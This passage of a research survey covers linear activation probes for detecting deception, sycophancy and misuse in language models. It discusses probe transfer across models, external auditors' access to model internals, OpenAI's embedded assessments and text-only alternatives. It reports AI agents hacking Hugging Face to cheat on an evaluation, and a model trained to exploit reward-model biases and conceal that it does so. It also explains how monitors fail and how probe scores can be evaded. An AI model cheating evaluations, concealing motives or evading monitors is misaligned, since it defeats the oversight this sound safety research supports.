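They did the same for sycophancy and tested the probes on ten datasets, five for each behaviour. Probes with three inputs transferred better between most pairs of datasets than probes that used every input. The largest gains were on pairs where ordinary probes had done badly, and some three-input probes did worse on the dataset they were trained on. The test sets contained between 22 and 201 examples. With 11 positives and 11 negatives, moving one positive from the top of the ranking to the bottom lowers the AUROC by 1/11, or about 0.09, so individual gains on the smallest sets could easily be noise.

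Yoo and Skapars (2026), in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, instead selected directions from the probe's own training data. They trained on role-played deception with Llama-3.1-8B and tested on two versions of the insider-trading scenario and on deliberate underperformance. To estimate the upper limit on performance, they searched for the directions that worked best on labelled examples from each test set. A probe using only 8 to 15 directions performed nearly as well as one trained on that test set, even though its weights came only from the role-playing data. The ordinary probe had therefore given its weight to the wrong directions, although the useful information was available.

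To choose directions without using test-set labels, the researchers showed a language model the training examples at the two ends of each direction. The model described the contrast and rated how well it would carry over to other kinds of deception. The researchers kept the 19 directions rated highest.

| Test set | All activations | 19 selected directions | Upper limit | Share of the gap closed |
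|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insider trading, report | 0.706 | 0.881 | 0.929 | 78% |
| Deliberate underperformance | 0.606 | 0.662 | 0.832 | 25% |

On the third set, the ordinary probe already reached 0.874, which left little room for improvement. The 19 directions with the most variation did much worse than the selected ones on the two sets in the table, so the gain doesn't come only from using fewer inputs. But the experiment covers one model and one training set, and the gain was smallest where the ordinary probe did worst. An AUROC of 0.662 is still too low for a useful alarm.

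### Why a separately trained model needs a new probe

When a model changes, a probe's weights may no longer match the model's activations, because two models can represent the same information in different coordinates. Suppose one model represents a statement as (3, 1), and the probe (1, 0) gives it a score of 3. A second model does the same computation with its activation space rotated by 90 degrees, so it represents the statement as (−1, 3), and the old probe gives a score of −1. Rotating the probe the same way gives (0, 1), which restores the score of 3.

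Separately trained models can differ by much more than a rotation, and many have activations of different lengths. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (Bakker and Louizos, 2026) tested Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, whose activations have the same length. Probes moved from one model to the other performed at chance.

Their solution is to replace the coordinates. They run a few hundred fixed texts, called anchors, through each model and describe every new activation u by its angle to each anchor's activation v:

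angle = arccos( u·v / (‖u‖‖v‖) )

Rotating the whole space leaves these angles unchanged, so a probe trained on them may work on another model. On average, the transferred probes kept 85% to 99% of the original probes' advantage over chance, depending on the type of task. Some transfers failed completely. A transferred probe that predicts whether a model's solution to a mathematics problem will be correct had an AUROC of 0.52 on GPT-OSS-20B, while probes trained on that model reached almost 0.79.

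Alpman and Altun used 600 unlabelled sentences to find the rotation that best matches one model's activations to another's, then applied it to the probe. Difference-of-means probes for properties of the prompt, such as whether it is safe, kept 94% to 99.5% of their advantage over chance. The AUROC of logistic regression probes for sycophancy fell from 0.82 to 0.62, partly because the label describes what a particular model does, and the models often gave in to the user on different questions. A developer could match the coordinates perfectly and still not know which questions the new model gives in on.

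Retraining a probe is usually better than transferring the old one if the labelled examples are still available, as Alpman and Altun advise. A new probe trained on only 4 labelled examples from the new model matched the transferred one on XSTest, and one trained on 57 matched it on difficult mathematics problems. Transfer is most useful when the original data are gone or a developer isn't allowed to share them.

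### Fine-tuning and compression

A fine-tuned model starts from the old model's weights, so its coordinates should stay closer to the original's. The largest test of this is Duan's *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (2026), which trained probes on two open models, changed the models in up to twelve ways and applied the old probes without adjustment. The changes included quantisation, which stores or computes the model's numbers at lower precision to save memory; LoRA fine-tuning, which trains a small set of added weights; and QLoRA, which does the same on a quantised model.

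| Change to the model | Median change in AUROC | Share of cases with a drop of 0.05 or more | Share of cases below 0.70 afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantisation | −0.002 to −0.006 | 1.9% | 0% |
| LoRA | −0.037 | 43% | 14% |
| QLoRA | −0.057 | 54% | 14% |

AUROC fell by at least 0.05 in 57% of cases for probes that detect personal information, but in only 8% for probes trained to separate requests a model should refuse from safe ones that resemble them. The practical damage was greater than the drop in AUROC suggests. For harmful requests, the median AUROC fell by only 0.024, but the share caught at a 1% false positive rate fell by 10 percentage points.

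Other results make it hard to predict which probes will keep working. Bakker and Louizos also tested probes on XSTest, which Duan's most stable probes came from, and on one of the same models. After the models were fine-tuned on a few hundred examples of refusals, the probes lost 5 to 8 points of AUROC (on a scale of 100) on Qwen2.5-7B and 8 to 10 on the 3-billion-parameter version. Probes based on angles to anchors lost about 1 point or less on the larger model and 3 to 4 on the smaller.

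Tsatsos found almost no loss in probe performance after much heavier training. The study tested probes from four base models on the developers' own chat versions and on DeepSeek's distilled versions, which were trained on 800,000 examples written or selected with a stronger reasoning model. The direction from safe to unsafe prompts had rotated by 17° to 35°, yet the AUROC on XSTest changed by between −0.011 and +0.027. The size of a rotation is a poor guide to whether a probe still works, because movement at right angles to the probe's weight vector doesn't affect its score. Despite the stable AUROC, the transferred probes raised more false alarms on the distilled models. At the same default threshold, they flagged 38% to 68% of the harmless prompts that sound alarming, up from 29% to 42% on the base models.

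Part of the disagreement may come from the choice of layer. Tsatsos picked the best layer from the training data, while Duan's figures cover six fixed layers, including some that a developer would probably not choose. Fine-tuning can also change what the model prefers or how it behaves, as when Gilg and colleagues trained a sadistic persona into Qwen. Both the old probe and the old labels may then be wrong.

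Developers can often repair the damage. When Duan trained new probes on the changed models, they recovered a median of 98% of the lost performance, so the changed models still contained the information. Another repair takes less work and needs no labels. The developer runs the same prompts through the old and new models, fits a map from the new activations to the old ones, and gives the mapped activations to the old probe. This brought the probes for personal information back to an AUROC of about 0.86, the same as before the change. It only works if the developer can still run the old model or has kept its activations.

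*Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) warns that training a model against a fixed probe can make the probe unreliable, because the probe's score can fall while the unwanted behaviour persists.

Even with identical weights and prompts, activations can differ, because computers round numbers differently depending on the numerical precision and on how many requests the server processes together. In *Same Probe, Different Numbers* (Khatri, 2026), changing these settings altered only 0.076% of probe verdicts at the end of the prompt. But the rounding differences sometimes changed which word the model wrote next, and 12.9% of verdicts changed where the generated text had diverged. AUROC hardly changed, which suggests that most of the changed verdicts were for examples that scored very close to the threshold, where a tiny shift can reverse the verdict with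 little effect on the ranking. These changes still matter to a developer who has to explain why one user's conversation raised an alarm, because the same conversation might not raise it on another server.

### What to measure again

After changing a model, the developer should first run the old labelled examples through the version that will serve users, with the precision, chat format and system prompt used in deployment. If the probe's AUROC or its catch rate at a low false positive rate has dropped, the developer should refit it. The threshold needs rechecking either way, since Tsatsos's probes raised more false alarms on the distilled models though their AUROC barely changed.

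Developers need to measure a probe's false positive rate on harmless traffic from the new setting. Alpman and Altun set a threshold for 5% false alarms on one collection of harmless prompts and got a higher rate on another. Developers should also break the rate down by length, language and subject, because the overall rate can be low even when the probe often flags one group's ordinary requests. To show with 95% confidence that a probe flags fewer than one harmless conversation in 1,000, a developer needs about 3,000 harmless conversations without a false alarm (0.999³⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05), and about 3,000 from each group to show the same for that group.

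The catch rate is harder to measure because it requires new positive examples, which should match how the model will be used. For a chat service, they should include long conversations in which the model has taken on a role, with questions about the subject under discussion. For an agent, they should include the files and tool outputs it will read. Retraining a text-only classifier on the same data is also worthwhile. Tsatsos's probes beat such a classifier by at least 0.15 in AUROC on XSTest, but their smallest lead on OR-Bench was 0.03.

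A developer without positive examples can't tell from the false positive rate alone whether a probe catches what it should. On long inputs, the averaging probe in the Gemini study flagged only 0.5% of the harmless ones but missed 99% of the attacks.

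## Who can read the activations of a deployed model

Rerunning old examples, refitting a probe and rechecking its threshold all require activations from the model that serves users. The company that trained the model can get these activations, but nearly everyone who relies on the model and most people who test it for safety can't. They have black-box access, which lets them only send inputs and read outputs. White-box access would also let them read the activations or weights.

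The table shows what access five parties usually have. Running a probe live means scoring a conversation while it is still in progress.

| Party | What it can read | Can it train a probe on the model? | Can it run one live? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Weights, activations and text | Yes | Yes |
| Company hosting an open-weight model | Weights, activations and text | Yes | Yes |
| Business calling a closed model over an API | Text, sometimes token probabilities | No | No |
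| Ordinary user of a closed model | Text | No | No |
| Outside auditor | Whatever the developer agrees to, usually text | Only if the agreement covers activations | Only with the developer's help |

### Hosts, customers and users

A company that hosts an open-weight model can probe it without the developer's help. Transformers, a software library that many researchers use, returns the activations of every layer if the user switches on one option. Programs built to serve many people at once normally return only text and token probabilities. One of them, SGLang, can also return activations, but that setting is off by default. With other serving programs, the host may have to write some code to get them.

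A business that pays another company to host an open-weight model sees only what the host sends back. But the business can download the same weights, run its saved conversations through its own copy, and score the resulting activations with a probe. These activations should match the original ones apart from rounding differences, as long as the business knows the full text that the model received and the host hasn't altered the model. The business can use this method to check answers after the host sends them, but not to block bad ones beforehand.

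Customers of a closed model have no copy to run. They get text from the API and sometimes log-probabilities, the logarithms of the probabilities the model gave the most likely next tokens. In 2025, OpenAI and Google offered these for some of their models, and Anthropic did not. Log-probabilities are enough to run the simple question-and-answer baseline that Hollinsworth and colleagues compared with their lie-detection probes, but not to train a probe on the model's activations.

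Two other services can be mistaken for access to a model's internals. Some developers sell embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent texts. A customer can train a linear classifier on them, but they usually come from a separate model, so the classifier is the kind of text-encoder baseline that Gilg and colleagues compared their probes with. Some developers also let customers fine-tune a closed model on their own examples, but the developer keeps the resulting weights.

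Ordinary users see least. If the model reasons in writing before it answers, they may get only a summary of the reasoning.

### What outside auditors usually get

An auditor's access depends on an agreement with the developer. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) found that outside evaluators often get only black-box access, sometimes with the model's written reasoning included. They also often get little time. Apollo Research, a company that tests models for scheming, and the UK's AI Security Institute each had less than a week to evaluate Claude Sonnet 4.5. Even with full access, that would be a tight schedule for a probing study, which requires collecting labelled examples, choosing a layer and running controls.

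Charnock and colleagues add a middle category, grey-box access, for limited access to a model's internals. Grey-box access can include activations, log-probabilities or both. They reserve "white-box" for full access, which also covers fine-tuning and gradients (calculations of how the output would respond to small changes inside the model). An auditor with grey-box access may therefore be able to train a probe or may have only log-probabilities, so any access agreement needs to specify which data the auditor will get.

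They then combine access to the model with information about it to define three levels.

| Level | Access to the model | Information | Standard in the EU code |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box | Minimal | "Best practice" |
| AL2 | Grey-box | Substantial | "The state of the art" |
| AL3 | White-box | Comprehensive | "More innovative" |

The last column refers to the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, whose signatories must give outside evaluators "appropriate" access. The code lists these three standards but doesn't define what access each involves, and Charnock and colleagues did the matching themselves. If their matching is right, a developer could follow current best practice under the code without letting any outsider read activations.

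Evaluators who get more access than customers have often been limited to text too. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), each participating company gave METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities, access to its most capable internal models. METR could read the models' raw written reasoning and received non-public information about how the company used and monitored AI. The access METR describes doesn't include activations.

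### The cost of running a probe and exporting activations

The main obstacle to probing a deployed model is getting permission to read its activations, since a linear probe takes little computation. A model with 70 billion weights does roughly 70 billion multiplications for each token, about one per weight. If its activations at each layer are 8,192 numbers, a linear probe at one layer adds 8,192 multiplications, or about one part in 8.5 million.

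Sending activations to someone else takes more resources, and how much more depends on what that person needs. At commonly used precision, each number takes 2 bytes, so one activation of 8,192 numbers takes 16,384 bytes, and a full set from 80 layers takes 80 times as much.

| What the developer sends | Per token | For 10,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| One probe score | 2 bytes | 20 kB |
| The text | About 4 bytes | 40 kB |
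| Activations from one layer | 16 kB | 164 MB |
| Activations from all 80 layers | 1.3 MB | 13 GB |

Researchers rarely need to export every activation, which would be impractical for a popular service because a billion tokens would produce about 1.3 million gigabytes. Gilg and colleagues fitted their preference probe on 4,000 tasks and read one activation from each. At this model's width, that training set would take 66 MB, and a search over all 80 layers would need only 5.2 GB. Once the probe is fitted, its scores take up less space than the text.

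The developer's engineers also have to change serving software they have tuned for speed, and training probes on very long inputs can run into memory limits, as it did for the Gemini probes. These are good reasons to charge for access or restrict it to short texts, but they don't explain why developers of closed models offer no access at all.

### Why developers withhold activations

One reason few people can read a deployed model's activations is that internal data can help a competitor reconstruct the model. Charnock and colleagues cite work showing that even log-probabilities can reveal a model's width, which is the number of values in each activation vector. This is possible because the model calculates its scores for all possible next tokens by multiplying a single final vector by a fixed table of weights.

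A tiny model with a width of 2 and three possible tokens might turn its final vector (a, b) into the scores a, b and a + b. The vector (3, 1) gives the scores (3, 1, 4), and (−1, 2) gives (−1, 2, 1). An outsider who sees only the scores will notice that the third is always the sum of the first two. Only two of the three scores can vary independently, so the width is 2. A real model may have more than 100,000 possible tokens and a width of 8,192, but the same kind of count works if the outsider can collect enough scores.

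Someone who also has the final vectors can recover the weights. Suppose the third token's score is pa + qb, with p and q unknown. The two examples give 3p + q = 4 and −p + 2q = 1, so p and q are both 1. In the larger model, 8,192 suitably varied vectors and their scores would determine the whole table. The earlier layers are harder to copy because they aren't simple linear operations, but a rival could use the activations from before and after a layer as training data to imitate it.

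Activations could also help someone get round a model's safeguards. Charnock and colleagues warn that an evaluator with access to safety classifiers could learn their weaknesses, and that an attacker could exploit them if this knowledge leaked. Misuse probes carry the same risk, because an attacker who could see a probe's score after every attempt could keep rewording a request until the score fell below the threshold. Developers therefore have a reason to hide the score even from the customers whose conversations produce it.

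Evaluators who work for several companies might also carry technical knowledge from one to another without meaning to. Providing secure access takes staff time, which may be scarce just before a release.

User privacy is another concern, because the model computes its activations from what users write, and a stored activation can reveal something about a private conversation even without the text. This is a strong reason not to give an auditor activations from real traffic, but a much weaker reason to withhold activations from a customer who wrote the prompt or an auditor who uses invented test cases.

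### Secure interfaces and on-site work

Charnock and colleagues think developers can probably manage these risks. They recommend structured access, in which evaluators use some grey-box or white-box tools through an API without getting the model's weights. For a linear probe, such a service could be quite simple. The auditor would send labelled texts, and the developer's system would run the model, fit the probe and return its scores on examples held out from training. The system could also repeat the fit with shuffled labels and return scores for random directions. The auditor could then judge the probe without receiving any activations.

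The service would need limits, because each probe score is a measurement of the activation. If auditors could submit their own weights, one could submit (1, 0, 0, …) to get the first entry of the activation, then (0, 1, 0, …) to get the second. After 8,192 such probes on the same text, the auditor would have the complete activation at one position in the text. The developer could prevent this by capping the number of probes per text or by rounding the scores. It could also log every query, in line with Charnock and colleagues' advice to record what evaluators do.

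The other main proposal is for auditors to work on the company's premises. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, argue that auditors should have access to model internals, training processes, company records and staff, in proportion to the scope of the audit and the confidence it is meant to provide. The most sensitive information could go to a few members of the auditing team, to read on site under a strict non-disclosure agreement. Charnock and colleagues list similar precautions from other industries, such as temporary accounts that are disabled automatically and rooms where visitors can read documents but not remove them. An auditor working this way could train probes on the developer's machines and take away only the results.

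Brundage and colleagues point out that companies already share sensitive information with financial auditors and possible buyers. The comparison is reasonable, but a stolen model can be copied at almost no cost, so the precautions may need to be stricter. The paper's contributors include people from Apollo Research, METR and Transluce, which all assess AI companies and would benefit from wider access. Developers may weigh the risks differently, though the contributors' interest in access doesn't make their argument wrong.

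Neither arrangement guarantees that the auditor is studying the right model. If the developer runs the probe and reports the scores, the auditor has to trust that the scores came from the model the public uses. Zero-knowledge proofs might help, since they let one party prove that it did a calculation correctly without revealing the data. Secure enclaves might also help. These are protected areas of a computer that its owner can't inspect. Charnock and colleagues say such tools probably need to become more efficient and easier to use before anyone can rely on them at scale.

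Brundage and colleagues define four "AI Assurance Levels", AAL-1 to AAL-4, by how much confidence an audit provides. Charnock and colleagues' similarly named levels describe what the auditor can use. AAL-1 is the best current practice, and at AAL-4 auditors could rule out significant deception by the developer. Brundage and colleagues consider AAL-3 and AAL-4 not yet feasible, so for now even an auditor who can read activations must take some of the developer's statements on trust.

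### Probes that developers already run

Developers can run probes on their deployed models, and at least two do. Google runs cyberattack probes on Gemini, and Anthropic uses probes in production as part of a system that screens Claude's conversations for attempts to get dangerous help. In January 2026, Anthropic said the current design of this system needed about 1% more computing.

These probes detect misuse, which is a different task from finding out what a model believes or prefers. An expert can usually tell from the conversation whether someone is asking for help with an attack, so the developer can label examples and measure how often the probe is wrong. The text may not show whether the model believes its own answer. A low error rate on cyberattacks is therefore no evidence that the same company can detect when a model is lying.

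A developer that already reads activations on live traffic could more easily try a linear probe for deception, which would add only 8,192 multiplications per token. Checking whether its alarms were right would be harder, because, as Smith and colleagues argue, nobody has good labelled examples of strategic deception.

Developers also examine internal signals before release, as Anthropic did when it looked for test awareness in Claude Mythos 5.2. Outsiders can read the resulting ratings in the system card, but they can't try a different probe on the same activations or check whether a simpler explanation fits.

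### The embedded assessments at OpenAI

The strongest recent push for deeper access came after hundreds of OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and data, in July 2026. According to Goodfire, the agents were looking for ways to cheat on an evaluation without getting caught. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of the finished model could not have detected the problem, because it arose much earlier in development. Apollo wants evaluators to work inside AI developers with the same access as employees.

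Anthropic pledged to admit such evaluators, and on September 12, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to do the same. According to Constantin's *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (2026), the principles OpenAI published for outside assessors on September 22 include giving the company time to fix problems before findings become public. In *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Apollo Research welcomed the companies' commitments but warned that the programmes might achieve little if evaluators lacked access or resources, or if their findings had little influence on decisions.

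OpenAI named its first four assessors on November 16 in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The table lists what each will study and the access that the assessor or OpenAI has announced.

| Assessor | Subject | Announced access | Are model internals listed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Selected models and training checkpoints, training data, test results, monitoring records, some researchers | No |
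| Goodfire | Monitoring and debugging of training runs, and alignment | Model internals, analysed with Goodfire's own software | Yes |
| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, including cases its monitors missed | Outputs from checkpoints, records of training and evaluation, monitoring records | No |
| Transluce | How well OpenAI's own tests detect deception, manipulation and reward hacking | A handful of models with their raw reasoning, selected tests, transcripts, safety documents | No |

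METR will be able to run checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved partway through training, and read what they write. Apollo Research will also get tools and computing power for its own tests. These could include work on activations, but there is no mention of it in the announced list. Goodfire is the only assessor whose announced task is to analyse model internals.

Goodfire's role is also the least like an audit. OpenAI says its own researchers will be the main readers of Goodfire's assessments and will use them to improve safety, although Goodfire will publish some findings as the work continues. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) compares the arrangement to contract work and cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. A contractor may still find serious problems, and help with interpretability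 could make OpenAI's models safer. But the public can be less sure of seeing an unfavourable result than it could with an assessor whose main task is to report on the company.

### What the assessors can publish

The terms for the other assessors are clearer. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will work within OpenAI for four months. The team plans two public reports, one about incentives in training and one about evaluations, internal use and whether OpenAI could detect subversion. OpenAI may ask Apollo Research to remove confidential information, including evidence for its conclusions, but may not ask for a removal just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo Research is allowed to explain how the removals affect its conclusions.

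Apollo Research can publish what OpenAI employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo Research can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo Research can say so and explain how this limits its conclusions.

Transluce, a nonprofit that studies model behaviour, has a six-week pilot with OpenAI that starts in early December. According to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, the nonprofit accepts no payment, though OpenAI covers computing costs and must approve the staff who take part. Transluce can ask for more access during the pilot and will report what it asked for and whether OpenAI agreed. It has editorial control over its report, but OpenAI may ask it to redact non-public information.

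Transluce will examine at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but it can't publish results about such models. The complete findings will go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. If a similar rule covered a probing study, an auditor who found a strong sign of deception in an unreleased model could tell only OpenAI and its board.

### Whether the access matches the promise

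Altman had promised "employee-like access", but Transluce says its access is "not comparable" to that. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, objects in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that the assessors have very narrow scopes and that only two of the four seem able to talk to employees. None can read the company's internal Slack messages. If an employee who isn't on an approved list contacts Apollo Research's team, the team must inform OpenAI before having a substantive conversation.

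Tomek Korbak, a safety researcher whom OpenAI had recently fired, called Altman's statement an overpromise that the company wanted to abandon quietly. Korbak had been OpenAI's technical contact for two outside evaluators who investigated the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluations exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. It also said assessors can ask to speak to more employees. Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work with outside assessors, said they were getting deep access to some of the company's most sensitive tools and models.

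The pilots, which OpenAI offered voluntarily, let outsiders see material they previously could not. But the announced terms give them much less access than an employee has. On December 4, EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reported Apollo Research's claim that OpenAI had narrowed its pilot. Researchers at Nightingale said the limits could prevent a definite finding.

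Most of this criticism concerns conversations, documents and the scope of the work. Full employee access would not necessarily include permission to read activations, since employees in other departments may not have it. An agreement would have to grant access to activations specifically, with enough time and computing power to use them.

It is also unclear whether Anthropic's pledge covers activations. The company pledged employee-level access, which could include activations if evaluators got the same permissions as its interpretability researchers. NPR mentions a recent METR report on how Anthropic uses AI to speed up model development, but evaluators can study that without activations.

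OpenAI says its pilots fulfill commitments under the White House Accord, a set of voluntary promises that AI companies made in September 2026. Mowshowitz finds this plausible but notes that OpenAI's announcement doesn't mention Altman's earlier, stronger pledge. An outside assessor can check whether a company follows its own safety procedures without running a probe, so a commitment to outside assessment does not by itself give anyone access to activations.

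## What is lost when only text is available

An auditor who can't read a model's activations can still read what the model writes, and can often collect a lot of it. Researchers can measure how much the missing activations matter by comparing detectors that use an open-weight model's activations with detectors that don't. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) made this comparison in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, while also varying the number of examples the auditor has and the size of the detector the auditor can train. If two combinations of these resources work equally well, an auditor who can't get one could ask for the other.

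The value of access depended on the task. For two of their three tasks, the researchers trained small classifiers of their own to audit. In one, the auditor estimates how much a classifier's average prediction differs between two groups of people. More queries or a larger detector reduced the error by up to 0.10, while seeing inside the classifier reduced it by 0.03 at most. This difference is calculated from the outputs, so the auditor mainly needs enough of them. In the other, a dishonest developer answers a query with the classifier's response to a different input. A detector that saw only yes-or-no answers stayed at an AUROC of about 0.50 however much data it had, because a single yes or no doesn't show which input it came from. With every layer visible, the average AUROC rose to about 0.69.

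### Detecting lies with and without activations

The third task was lie detection on four open-weight models: Mistral 24B, Gemma 27B, Llama 70B and Qwen 72B. The transcripts came from Liars' Bench, a dataset of lies and honest answers by open-weight models. In the training data, a user asks whether a statement is true, and a system prompt tells the model to be truthful or to deceive. An answer counts as a lie if the system prompt called for deception and the model misjudged a statement that it otherwise judges correctly.

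At the lowest level of access, the detector received only the question and the reply. The researchers then added eight numbers summarising the probabilities the model assigned to the words of its reply, followed by activations from six depths, starting near the output and moving back towards the input. They call the detector a probe, but it is a small neural network, so the results show how useful activations are in general rather than what a linear probe can extract from them.

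Adding the hidden layer nearest the output raised the AUROC by 0.13 on average, and each further layer added 0.01 or less. More data helped most when the detector used no hidden layers.

| | 100 transcripts | 3,000 transcripts |
|---|---|---|
| No hidden layers | about 0.73 | 0.90 |
| One hidden layer | 0.92 | 0.98 |

An auditor with access to one layer and 100 transcripts therefore does slightly better than one with 3,000 transcripts and no layers. Access to the layer improved performance by about 0.19 when the auditor had little data and 0.08 when the auditor had plenty. With 3,000 transcripts, making the detector 25 times larger added at most 0.035.

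These averages hide large differences between models. With only the text of the reply, the AUROC was 0.78 on Mistral and 0.91 on Gemma. Full access raised it by 0.21 on Mistral and 0.08 on Gemma. Mistral was also the only model where more data could make up for missing layers. A rule about access based on one of these models could easily be wrong for another.

If one layer is nearly enough, a developer could share much less than a full set of activations. But the most useful layer is close to the model's final vector, which can help an outsider copy the output weights. A developer worried about copying might prefer to share a middle layer or to run the detector in-house.

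The gain of 0.13 probably overstates what a competent auditor loses without activations. The detector received the text as compressed word counts, so it had no information about word order and could not look anything up. A human auditor could check each answer against an encyclopedia. Every lie in these data is a wrong answer, so this check would find the lies, and its only false alarms would be genuine mistakes. The activations also had an advantage over the text. They may carry traces of the instruction to deceive, because the model processed the system prompt, which the detector was not given.

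Goyal and colleagues raise this possibility themselves, and their tests on other kinds of lies support it. They applied the trained detectors, without retraining, to three further parts of Liars' Bench. In one, a model denies knowing something because the user has announced a harmful purpose. In another, it gives such a user a different answer from the one it gives under neutral conditions. In the third, it claims the opposite of its established description of itself. With full access and the most data, the detectors' average AUROC was 0.99 on the kind of lie used in training and 0.67 on the new kinds.

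On Llama, the detector did best on false self-descriptions, where the system prompt can also tell the model to lie. It did no better than chance (0.49) on changed answers to users with harmful purposes. The AUROC on those lies was highest with word probabilities alone and fell somewhat when the researchers added activations. Training on more than about 560 transcripts slightly lowered the average AUROC across all the new kinds of lie for detectors that used hidden layers, although the same detectors kept improving on the original kind.

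The likely explanation is overfitting, since hundreds of activation entries can hold much more detail about one type of lie than eight summary numbers can. Some of the new labels may also be doubtful. Smith and colleagues questioned whether a similar case, Gemma's wrong answers about virology, was an attempt to deceive. In either case, data can substitute for access only if the auditor already has examples of the kind of lie in question. An auditor who doesn't know what kind of lie to expect should expect a score closer to 0.67 than to 0.99, and neither more layers nor more transcripts of the wrong kind will reliably raise it.

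### Why other comparisons disagree

Some researchers report that activations contain far more than a model's output reveals, and others find almost no difference. Much of the disagreement comes from how they measure the output.

In *Correctness Is a Direction*, Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026) used 50 labelled questions to find the average difference between a model's activations for correct and incorrect answers. They then scored each candidate answer along that direction and picked the highest-scoring one. Across five models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, this beat the models' own choices by 10 to 32 percentage points on school science questions and by 38 to 52 points on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that tend to elicit false answers from models. The researchers conclude that the models have more information about correctness than their output reflects.

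In this experiment, a model's "own choice" is the answer whose text it assigns the highest probability after the question, without having seen the alternatives. By this measure, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model got only 48% of four-option science questions right. Most people would show a model all the options and ask for a letter. *Do Hidden States Know More Than the Model Says? Mostly Not* (2026) compares the hidden-state direction with that method, and the result reverses. The direction scored below the model's best lettered answers in all 36 comparisons on knowledge benchmarks. On those benchmarks, the model seemed to have hidden knowledge because the direction had been compared with a weak baseline.

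TruthfulQA was the exception, but it doesn't clearly show hidden knowledge either. Its wrong answers are often confident misconceptions, so 50 examples might be enough to learn that the more cautious answer is usually right. When Armstrong and colleagues used the direction from science questions instead, the gain on TruthfulQA was only 5 to 13 points on the three smallest models. A text classifier trained on the same 50 examples would help show how much of the remaining gain comes from style.

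They also tried using the direction to choose among five answers a model had written to each trivia question. Accuracy fell from 36.0% to 35.3%, whereas perfect choices would have raised it to 46.7%. They attribute this to the difference in format between short answers and full sentences.

Activations usually add a little to stronger baselines. *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses* (2026) added hidden states to a baseline that combined the available output-side information. This raised the AUROC on multiple-choice questions by 0.03 for Qwen and 0.06 for Llama. On a task where the labels depended on whether an identifier exists in a fixed knowledge base, the gain was less than 0.005. Knowing which identifier was involved already gave an AUROC of 0.98 for Qwen, so there was hardly any room to improve. Hidden states alone did better on this task than on the multiple-choice one,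 so the small gain doesn't mean that they contain little information.

How much is lost without activations depends on the property being predicted as well as the baseline. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) reports that using hidden states to predict whether answers were correct changed accuracy by between −2.5 and +3.0 percentage points compared with the best prompt-based predictor, which is within the noise. The paper sensibly explains that correctness depends on facts about the world that the model may not represent, whereas the model's own computation determines whether it refuses or makes something up, so its activations must reflect this at some point. Deception should be more like refusal, because it depends on what the model is doing and not only on the facts.

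Even so, the advantage for deception may be small. According to Goyal and colleagues, a 2025 comparison by Parrack, Attubato and Heimersheim found that white-box deception probes only weakly outperformed black-box ones. This is compatible with a gain of 0.13 over word counts, because activations add less when the text-only method is better than counting words.

In *Revealing economic facts* (2025), however, a linear model trained on hidden states and a few dozen labelled examples often estimated statistics, especially less common ones, more accurately than the language model's text output did. This held for language models with 1 to 70 billion parameters, including one that reasons at length before answering. The labelled examples gave the linear model some information that the text output lacked, such as the typical size of the numbers. But even for statistics without labels, the researchers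 got more accurate estimates than the text output by transferring what they had learned from other statistics. A language model can evidently hold a rough numerical estimate that it doesn't express in its text, without any intention of hiding it.

### Turning activations into text

A detector trained on labels finds only what the labels describe, but auditors often don't know what to look for. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool for this situation, built at Anthropic from two modified copies of the model under study.

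One copy, the verbaliser, takes in a single activation h and writes a short text z about it. The other, the reconstructor, takes in only that text and tries to produce the original activation. Training adjusts both copies to reduce the average of

‖h − R(z)‖²

where R(z) is the reconstructed activation. The finished tools accounted for 60% to 80% of the variation in the activations. Nothing in this formula requires the text to be true or even readable. To start the copies off with readable text, the researchers first trained them on summaries written by another Claude model. Paraphrasing the explanations or translating them into French reduced the quality of the reconstruction only slightly, so the copies don't seem to rely on a private code.

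The researchers tested the tool on a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 with a hidden motive. Its training data included a fictional Oxford study of the biases of reward models, which score a model's answers during training. Further training taught it to exploit those biases, for example by putting chocolate in recipes, and to conceal that it was doing so. AI agents acting as auditors had to find the common cause of the model's odd habits. According to Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), agents with the tool but no access to the training data succeeded 12% to 15% of the time. Agents without the tool succeeded less than 3% of the time, even with other interpretability tools.

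The tool helped the agents work out why the model had its odd habits, which a model trained to conceal its motive won't explain. It didn't significantly increase the number of habits they found. Anyone who asks for enough recipes can see those habits in the text.

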